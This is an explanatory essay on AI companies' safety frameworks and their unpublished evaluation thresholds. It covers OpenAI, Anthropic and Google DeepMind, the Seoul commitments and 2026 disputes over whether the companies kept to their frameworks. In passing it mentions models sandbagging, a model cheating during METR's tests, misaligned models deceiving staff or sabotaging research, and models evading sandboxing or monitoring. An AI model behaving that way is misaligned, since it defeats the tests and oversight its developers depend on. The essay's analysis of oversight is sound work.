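# Can an AI company be held to an evaluation threshold it did not publish in advance?

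## What safety frameworks are and where evaluation thresholds fit in

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it tests its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and how it responds to the results. The main promise is that once a model becomes dangerous enough, the company will put stronger protections in place before releasing it, and in some cases before developing it further. Companies usually describe "dangerous enough" in words, but they check whether a model fits the description with tests that produce scores, so somebody inside the company has to decide which score counts as a warning. Often the company doesn't publish that figure. Suppose a company privately sets a warning level of 60 on a hacking test, a new model scores 70, and the company releases it with its ordinary protections. The question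 is whether the company has broken its promise, given that nobody outside knew about the 60.

Several steps lie between the score and the promise, and at least one of them requires human judgment. The question therefore can't be settled just by noting that the company crossed its own threshold, or that it never promised the public anything about a score of 60.

### How the frameworks spread

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that developers keep their protective measures ahead of their systems' dangerous capabilities. A developer would write down which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR also wanted the adoption of such a policy to be a reliable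 signal to outsiders of how likely a developer was to notice danger and respond to it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also from 2023, described practices that included specifying risk thresholds in advance and committing to particular measures at each one. The document accompanied a request that companies publish their AI safety policies.

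People in the field also call these promises if-then commitments: if a model turns out to have a certain ability, then the company takes certain measures. This lets a company commit to expensive protections but pay for them only if a model makes them necessary. That was useful in 2024 because, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), even the best models of that year probably couldn't greatly increase the number of people able to use catastrophic weapons, and it was hard to know whether later models would.

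The AI Seoul Summit turned a practice of a few companies into something closer to an industry norm. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Nine of them contained capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would require stronger safeguards.

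### What the Seoul signatories promised about thresholds

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, in which signatories undertake to "set out thresholds" at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They agree to explain how they arrived at these thresholds and to give examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. They also agree to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, monitor how close it is to doing so, and set out the process they'll follow if it does. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.

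The text covers the level of risk that a company will not accept, but it has no separate provision on the test scores the company uses to judge whether it has reached that level. A signatory could publish its thresholds in words, keep every score internal, and reasonably argue that it had done what it agreed to do.

The definitions at the end of the document complicate that argument. They include the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but don't specify who should be able to do so. An internal score is enough if only the company needs to make the assessment, but a threshold in words with no published test looks inadequate if governments or the public need to make it too. The transparency provision doesn't settle the matter either. Under it, companies should be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where publication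 would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they hold back with trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate".

At the close of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

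### From a feared harm to a safeguard

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the main kinds of threshold a company could set. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger, since better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computing. A limit on risk itself would be the most direct. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how such a limit might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, but the likelihood is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators can set a tolerable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because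 they have data on past failures, and AI developers have very little such data. So most companies have settled on capability thresholds, which the Forum regards as a workable compromise.

OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks shows how a capability threshold relates to the rest of a safety framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each area of concern, the company works out how a model could contribute to harm on that scale. In cybersecurity, the concern at the "High" level is that a model could automate and multiply existing kinds of attack and so upset the current balance between attackers and defenders.

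OpenAI derives the capability threshold from this. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways a model might do this: automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. The definition doesn't include a score, and a reader has to decide what makes a target reasonably hardened and how often a model must succeed before a bottleneck is gone.

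OpenAI then runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model that the framework covers. These tests measure proxies for the ability OpenAI is worried about, because testers can't try the model out on real companies. To get the most out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses, run it at its most capable settings, and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the same model's abilities.

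Each automated test has what OpenAI calls an indicative threshold, a level of performance "pre-determined to indicate that a deployment may have reached a capability threshold". This is an evaluation threshold, the result on a particular test that a company treats as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's definition gives no figure. "Pre-determined" means that OpenAI fixes the level before it sees the result, which constrains the company, but it can do this without telling anyone outside. The word "may" means that reaching the level is a warning, not yet a finding that the model has reached the capability threshold. Google uses similar language. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks.

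In the determination, the company decides whether the model has reached the capability threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results together with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model hasn't reached the High capability threshold and recommend nothing further. It can also find that the model has crossed that threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. OpenAI doesn't say that a score above an indicative threshold is enough by itself to show that the model has crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

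When OpenAI determines that a model is High in cybersecurity, it requires security controls that meet its High standard, protections against misuse before it releases the model, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

In practice the steps overlap. OpenAI undertakes to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. Something like this happened in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that preliminary test results for a model named Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work at that stage. OpenAI made the determination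 on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* stated that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

No formula converts the wording of a capability threshold into a test score. Suppose the hacking test from the opening example consists of 100 simulated break-ins. One company might set its evaluation threshold at 40, to leave a margin for abilities that the testers failed to draw out. Another might choose 80 because it thinks the simulated networks are much easier to break into than real ones. Both companies could be honestly interpreting the same sentence about reasonably hardened targets. A model can therefore exceed the evaluation threshold without having reached the capability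 threshold, or be dangerous despite scoring below the evaluation threshold. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed how to determine when a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

This matters for the company that scored 70 against a private evaluation threshold of 60. Under a framework like OpenAI's, a company must add safeguards when it determines that a model has reached the capability threshold, and the score is evidence for that determination. If the company examined the 70 carefully and concluded that the test was too easy, it may have done what it promised. If it ignored the score, or raised the evaluation threshold to 75 after seeing the result, it's much harder to say that it followed a process with pre-determined levels. An outsider who has never seen the original threshold can't tell which of these happened.

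### Three senses of "voluntary"

Companies and governments have called the Seoul commitments voluntary, and people tend to apply the word to the frameworks themselves. "Voluntary" can mean that a company is free to choose whether to adopt a framework, to decide what goes into it, or to depart from it after publishing it. These freedoms are easy to confuse, but a company can have one without the others.

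In practice, even companies that had signed at Seoul could go without adopting a framework. In December 2025, well after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

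Companies have even more freedom over what their frameworks contain. The Seoul text allows them to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors, and the frameworks vary a good deal in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use by its peers would score 54 percent, triple the median. It also criticized commitments so vague that a reader can't determine whether the company has kept them. By July 2026 several leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

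Companies can change their own safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The Seoul signatories had agreed that companies could make such changes if they explained them publicly.

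A company departs from its framework when it leaves the published promise in place and does something else. This is different from rewriting the framework or using an exception the company wrote in beforehand. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but only if it acknowledges the change publicly, keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's, and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Acting on that clause would comply with the framework, while quietly skipping the safeguards would be a departure. The Seoul signatories promised to adhere to their commitments but attached no penalty to failure, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said at the time that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

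Law has begun to remove this freedom to depart from a framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal requirements. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company there still writes most of its own promises, but it can now break the law by not keeping them.

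## How companies set evaluation thresholds and which ones they publish

A company that must follow its own framework under California law still decides which test scores count as warnings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all choose these scores internally, but they differ in what they reveal. Anthropic first published a figure in its policy and has since moved towards written arguments. OpenAI sets its figures before testing but doesn't include them in its frameworks. Google DeepMind reports that a model has passed a warning level, but in its best-known case it didn't give the level.

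### Anthropic's move from pass marks to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. One way for a model to reach the third level was to show early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined those signs as a 50 percent aggregate success rate on tasks listed in an appendix, so anyone could read the evaluation threshold before the company tested its next model.

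Under the policy, Anthropic planned to retest a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. To leave a safety margin, it aimed to set the warning score low enough that a model reaching it would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model that just missed the warning score in one round should therefore still be below the danger level in the next. This only works if abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute and testers draw out most of what the model can do.

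In the second version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the pass mark with capability thresholds described in words. One of them was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. To release a model without stronger safeguards, the company now had to argue that the model was far enough below such a threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it was. The board had to approve changes to the policy.

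Before version 3, Anthropic also said that it would not specify some thresholds in advance. A company that doesn't yet know which tests will be informative has a decent reason for this, since a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be too easy next year. But it also means that nobody can later compare the result with an earlier promise.

Anthropic still publishes numerical evaluation thresholds in its system cards. In one test, a model must speed up code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. Anthropic set the threshold at a fourfold speed-up, which it considered equivalent to four to eight hours of skilled human work. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, achieved a speed-up of about 34 times. Anthropic acknowledged that most of its automated tests of AI research ability had become too easy to rule out that the model had reached the capability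 threshold. It turned to other evidence, including a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of tooling improvements, and Anthropic determined that it had not reached the capability threshold.

Anthropic had published the fourfold figure with an earlier model, so outsiders could have known it before that test. When a company discloses a threshold after testing one model, outsiders have some notice of it for the next, even if the company never promised to keep it. But a reader who knew the figure would still have predicted the wrong determination, because the score was more than eight times the threshold, while the staff survey supported the opposite conclusion.

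Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies more openly on this kind of reasoning. Anthropic now publishes risk reports in which it argues how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can judge whether the argument is sound, which they couldn't do with a score alone. But it's harder to show that Anthropic broke a rule, because an argument can be weak without violating any limit the company set in advance.

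### OpenAI's pre-determined levels

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. When it published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework applies parts of that approach to meet legal requirements, including SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

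The newer framework sorts models into risk tiers. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model offers help equivalent to what public resources provide, or technical assistance with known methods of attack. Most of the wording for Tiers 2 and 3 comes from the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls these "measurable thresholds" but publishes no measurements alongside them. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and there are no tiers for harmful manipulation.

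In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI connects the descriptions to test results using indicative thresholds, which are "pre-determined" levels of performance. It again gives no figures. OpenAI's own team develops the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI doesn't say who sets the level for a particular test or who may change it later.

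OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk shows how much judgment goes into setting one. A model reaches the High level if it can give "novices", people with a basic technical background, meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. Since OpenAI can't let novices make weapons, it tests whether a model can supply critical information at five stages, from the initial idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online. Someone then has to estimate which score on these tests corresponds to meaningful help for a novice in a real laboratory.

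OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that have the capability, and recall is the share of models with the capability that the test flags. A company can raise one and lower the other by moving the evaluation threshold. Suppose three out of ten models are dangerous. A low threshold might flag six models, including all three dangerous ones, for a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent. A higher threshold might flag only two, both dangerous, which raises precision to 100 percent but misses one dangerous model. For catastrophic risks, it seems better to accept some false alarms, but accepting them makes it less plausible to treat every score above the threshold as proof of danger.

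OpenAI says that at least some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new capability threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. A low score is therefore more conclusive than a high one, provided the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. If a model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), OpenAI plans to either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

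OpenAI says the final determination "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This judgment can override a score, so OpenAI could find that a model has the capability despite a reassuring score, or lacks it despite a worrying one.

OpenAI gives the final decision on that determination to its chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Company leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The board is therefore the main internal check that doesn't depend on the people who want to release the model, but OpenAI doesn't require the board or its committee to review each determination.

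### What counted in two cybersecurity tests

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it previewed in June 2026, includes a test with something close to a published threshold. Testers had the model attack Chromium and Firefox, two browser projects whose developers work hard on security. The model found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), but it did not on its own produce a working full-chain exploit, which links several flaws into a complete attack. OpenAI gave this as evidence that the model had not crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

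The standard in this case is understandable without a percentage, since a complete attack on a hardened browser would have been a strong warning. But OpenAI disclosed the result and its significance after the test, and didn't say that one such attack would have been enough for a Critical determination. It also cautioned that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used", and gave this uncertainty as one reason for adding stronger safeguards and releasing the model in phases.

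ExploitBench is a more conventional test, in which a model has to develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. Astra, OpenAI's next major model, scored 100 percent. OpenAI did not disclose what score it had set in advance as a warning. It was also concerned that the model might have already seen the answers in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

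OpenAI then had experts direct the model at a hardened browser and operating system, where it built complete attacks. Even a perfect benchmark score had left questions unanswered, and setting the evaluation threshold at 60 or 90 percent wouldn't have resolved them. This supports OpenAI's preference for a broader judgment, but it doesn't explain why the company withheld the threshold after the test was over and the score was public.

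Outside evaluators face similar uncertainty. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete about half the time. After METR discarded attempts in which the model had cheated, it had no data for several informative long tasks. Its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If OpenAI had published a threshold of 40 hours for this test, the estimate would have exceeded it, but the confidence interval would have included values well below 40 hours.

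METR did not consider the number a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So an outside group also relied on broad judgment, and it could do this because the description of the capability was public.

OpenAI's definition of the Critical threshold for self-improvement is one of the few places where it has published a number in advance. A model is Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a generation's worth of progress possible in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. For the second condition, the acceleration must last several months, and OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of how long a generation might then take. The one-fifth figure is part of the capability threshold, not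 a test score. OpenAI also calls it a lagging indicator, so a company that waited for this evidence would confirm the capability only after months of very fast progress.

### When a company cannot rule out a capability

A framework can require stronger safeguards once evidence shows that a model has a dangerous capability, or it can require them unless evidence shows that the model lacks it. The choice matters most when tests are inconclusive, and companies have increasingly taken the second, more cautious option. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it had not determined that the model had definitely done so.

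OpenAI has made the same approach part of its safety margins by treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The margin comes from how the company handles uncertainty after testing. OpenAI doesn't give a numerical margin, such as a warning level ten points below the estimated danger level.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI says it is "treating" all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in both cybersecurity and biology. This wording commits the company to the corresponding safeguards without requiring it to claim that the models definitely have the capability. OpenAI is firmer about self-improvement, stating that none of the three reaches the High threshold.

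OpenAI first applied the approach to a Critical threshold in August 2026, with Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company had reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused some work and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including during training. It made the firm determination more than three weeks later.

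If a company adopts the stronger safeguards whenever it's uncertain whether a model needs them, outsiders can see that it has responded without knowing whether the evaluation threshold was 60 or 70. The unpublished score matters more when the company says it can rule out the need for them. Another company might find the same test results inconclusive, and without a published standard it's hard to tell whether the first company had better evidence or a greater tolerance for risk.

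OpenAI has been more specific about its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that when the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This rule is structured like a "cannot rule out" determination, but it includes a time limit and a default action that OpenAI has published. An evaluation threshold could work similarly, with the company adding safeguards above a certain score unless it can show within a set time that the score is misleading.

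### What OpenAI publishes and what it can change

OpenAI promises to publish information about its test results for major releases, including the scope of testing, the capability evaluations in each area, the reasoning behind the decision to release, and the safeguards for a model beyond a High threshold. The list doesn't include indicative thresholds. OpenAI may also summarize or redact the results where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Employees can learn more than the public because they may request a summary of the results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't promise them the thresholds either.

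The main publication is the system card, which companies release with the model. Astra's card appeared on 3 September 2026, two days after the Critical determination, and OpenAI has revised it several times since. According to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company corrected health-related scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original tests, and it had earlier removed a chart from the section on how the model reasons about being graded. Dated corrections are good practice, but they show that a published score can change after release. To compare a score with an evaluation threshold, a reader would need to know which version of the test produced it.

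OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for its safeguards. For each one it identifies, it will choose a way to measure how well the safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold" that it should meet. The framework doesn't include figures for these thresholds either. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 91.5 percent is enough depends on what the other layers of protection catch and on the standard OpenAI set, which it did not state alongside the result.

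*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the April 2025 text, raised a related objection. It found that the new version explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together but said little about how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also expressed moderate worry about the capability thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. Publishing the evaluation thresholds would only partly answer this criticism, because a company could disclose exactly which score triggers its safeguards and still be free to decide how strong those safeguards need to be.

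Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and company leadership decides. Under the newer framework, several senior officials may propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go for oversight to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company, which is responsible for compliance in the European Union. OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, so the public may learn of a change up to a month after it takes effect.

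Even that protection covers only the text of the framework, which doesn't include the evaluation thresholds. OpenAI could therefore raise the warning level on a hacking test from 60 to 75 without changing either document. It might keep a careful internal record of its reasons, but neither framework requires it to publish such a change, and an outsider couldn't detect it by comparing two versions of the framework.

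OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, announced in August 2026, could have addressed this. Axios reported that most of the existing document dates back to 2023. OpenAI described the rewrite more mildly, saying it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, although it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level.

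OpenAI has since begun to require its new monitoring system for models "of Sol capability or higher" during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. This defines a threshold by comparison with an existing model. Outsiders can at least test that model themselves, but they would still need to know which abilities OpenAI compares and how it treats a model that is stronger in some areas and weaker in others.

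OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company, and another before public release. At each stage, the company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is moving towards judging the evidence and protections as a whole. This may lead to better decisions than a single score could support, but it's harder for outsiders to check those decisions against a rule set beforehand.

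In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set shared limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), developers would commit not to cross certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. As a first step, OpenAI published some of its internal measurements. On the logarithmic scale it uses, where lower values mean better prediction, GPT-3.5 stood at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

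A limit of this kind would give everyone notice before a developer trained the next model, but it would measure danger much less directly than a hacking test does. The Vanguard USA lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged, including that perplexity doesn't map directly onto tasks and that extended reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Developers also measure perplexity on different data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can read the figures but can't easily reproduce them. As of late November, no other developer had agreed to the proposal.

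### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind separates the warning from the determination more explicitly than OpenAI does. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", which are capability thresholds described in words, and pairs them with early warning tests. Each test has an alert threshold, set so that a model reaches it while still some distance from the capability level. That margin has to cover any progress that might occur before the next round of tests, much as Anthropic's sixfold buffer did in 2023. The alert threshold should therefore be lower if a company tests less often or its models improve faster.

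Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, is the clearest example. The relevant capability threshold was Cyber Uplift Level 1, at which a model could significantly assist with high-impact cyberattacks and cut their cost or resource needs by a factor of ten or more. Google DeepMind tested the model on hacking challenges covering key attacker skills, and it solved 6 of the 12 hardest. The company reported that this performance passed the alert threshold, but determined that the model had not reached Cyber Uplift Level 1.

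These two findings are compatible. Solving half of the hardest exercises shows that a model has many useful skills, but a real attacker also has to combine such skills against a target that isn't designed as a puzzle, and the capability threshold depends on how much the model lowers the cost of the whole operation. Google DeepMind took the result to mean that a later version might reach the level within a few months. In response to the alert, it sped up its work on mitigations and planned more frequent tests, but it didn't apply the safeguards that reaching the capability level would have required.

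Google DeepMind published the score and disclosed that it exceeded the alert threshold, but did not publish the threshold itself. Readers can infer that the threshold was no higher than the model's result, but they can't tell whether 3 solved challenges would have been enough or whether the company had changed the threshold before the test. Google DeepMind told the public more than OpenAI usually does, since it disclosed that the model had crossed an internal threshold, but less than Anthropic, which published both the score and the threshold in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

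Google DeepMind's framework calls for a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and internal governance councils review that plan. Outsiders have no formal role in setting the threshold. If someone accused the company of ignoring an alert, the question would be whether it had prepared and followed a reasonable plan. The safeguards for the capability level itself would matter only if the company had also determined, or should have determined, that the model had reached that level.

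### How the frameworks score on measurable thresholds

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025. It assesses twelve frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The assessors graded what each company had written, so a company with good private procedures and a vague framework would score badly. This limits the assessment as a measure of how safe a company is, but it's appropriate for finding out what outsiders can hold the company to.

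SaferAI asks for two kinds of measurable threshold. A key risk indicator is a signal of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator measures whether the safeguards are working, such as the share of harmful requests that they block. A company should pair them in advance, so that if the risk indicator passes one level, the control indicator must reach another. OpenAI's indicative and efficacy thresholds fit this structure, and SaferAI would mostly want OpenAI to write down the figures and the link between them.

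The overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, with a median of about 18. SaferAI identified the lack of quantitative risk tolerances as one of the main gaps. A quantitative risk tolerance states how likely a given amount of harm may be before a company considers the risk unacceptable. Without one, even a published evaluation threshold is hard to assess. A reader might know that a company worries when a model solves 6 out of 12 hacking challenges, but not what probability of a major cyberattack the company would accept when it chose that threshold.

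## Disputes in 2026 over whether companies kept to their thresholds

Outsiders who accused AI companies of breaking their safety frameworks in 2026 could rarely cite an evaluation threshold, because the companies hadn't published one. They argued from the wording of the frameworks instead, and the companies answered with their own interpretations or with tests that nobody outside the companies had seen. Three of the main disputes were about OpenAI and one about Google. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks how AI companies change and apply their safety policies, made most of the accusations. No court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on any of them by early December 2026.

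### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the capability threshold but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, operating consistently, and running an attack from start to finish. It uses a separate test for each skill, in which models solve professional-level hacking puzzles, exploit real flaws in web applications, or carry out complete attacks on a simulated network. Each test has a warning level, called a canary threshold, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but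 not sufficient for a model to be High.

OpenAI published the scores without the canary thresholds, but a reader can narrow one of them down. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had missed the threshold on at least one test. The two models did equally well on the puzzles, so at least one threshold should lie in the gap between their scores on the web applications, which rose from 87 to 90 percent, or on the simulated network, where the share of scenarios solved rose from 53 to 80 percent. This assumes that OpenAI didn't move the threshold when it added new network scenarios. In the same system card, OpenAI did publish an indicative threshold of 36.4 percent for a biology test, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, so it doesn't regard every such figure as too sensitive to release.

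The critics objected to what OpenAI did after the High classification, not to the classification itself. The relevant promise is in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where one column describes the risks of a High cybersecurity model and the next lists the safeguards. The first risk is that automated attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The second is that, in conjunction with a "Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could itself get around sandboxing or monitoring might leave OpenAI unable to track and mitigate all its other risks. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy, but it includes protections against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

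OpenAI held that a High cybersecurity model needs the misalignment protections only if it also has long-range autonomy. The full row allows this reading, since the protections can be taken to answer the second risk, but the safeguards column alone implies that every High cybersecurity model needs them. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, said it had intended the narrower reading, and promised to make this explicit in later versions.

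The broader reading seems more natural to me than OpenAI's, since people look in the safeguards column to find out what the company must do. But OpenAI's reading has some support, because the column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard belongs to a particular risk. In a second table, next to its definition of long-range autonomy, OpenAI gives a potential response, which is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. The sentence doesn't mention autonomy as a condition, but its place in the autonomy row may imply one. Read literally, it would also have required such a report for earlier models that were High only in biology. Courts often interpret ambiguous contract terms against the party that drafted them, but that doesn't tell us how a regulator would treat a safety framework.

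If the broader reading is right, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its models for about five months, but only asynchronously, without checking each action before it took effect. OpenAI acknowledged this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Its other measures dealt mainly with users. Fortune (2026) reported at launch that OpenAI was holding back full automated access to the model and limiting sensitive hacking uses to vetted security professionals. Such restrictions do little to stop a model from misbehaving inside the company.

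Under OpenAI's reading, the dispute depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on version 2.0 of that test, compared with 64 percent for its predecessor and 65.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. OpenAI didn't say what score would have counted as a sign of autonomy, and it may not have set one.

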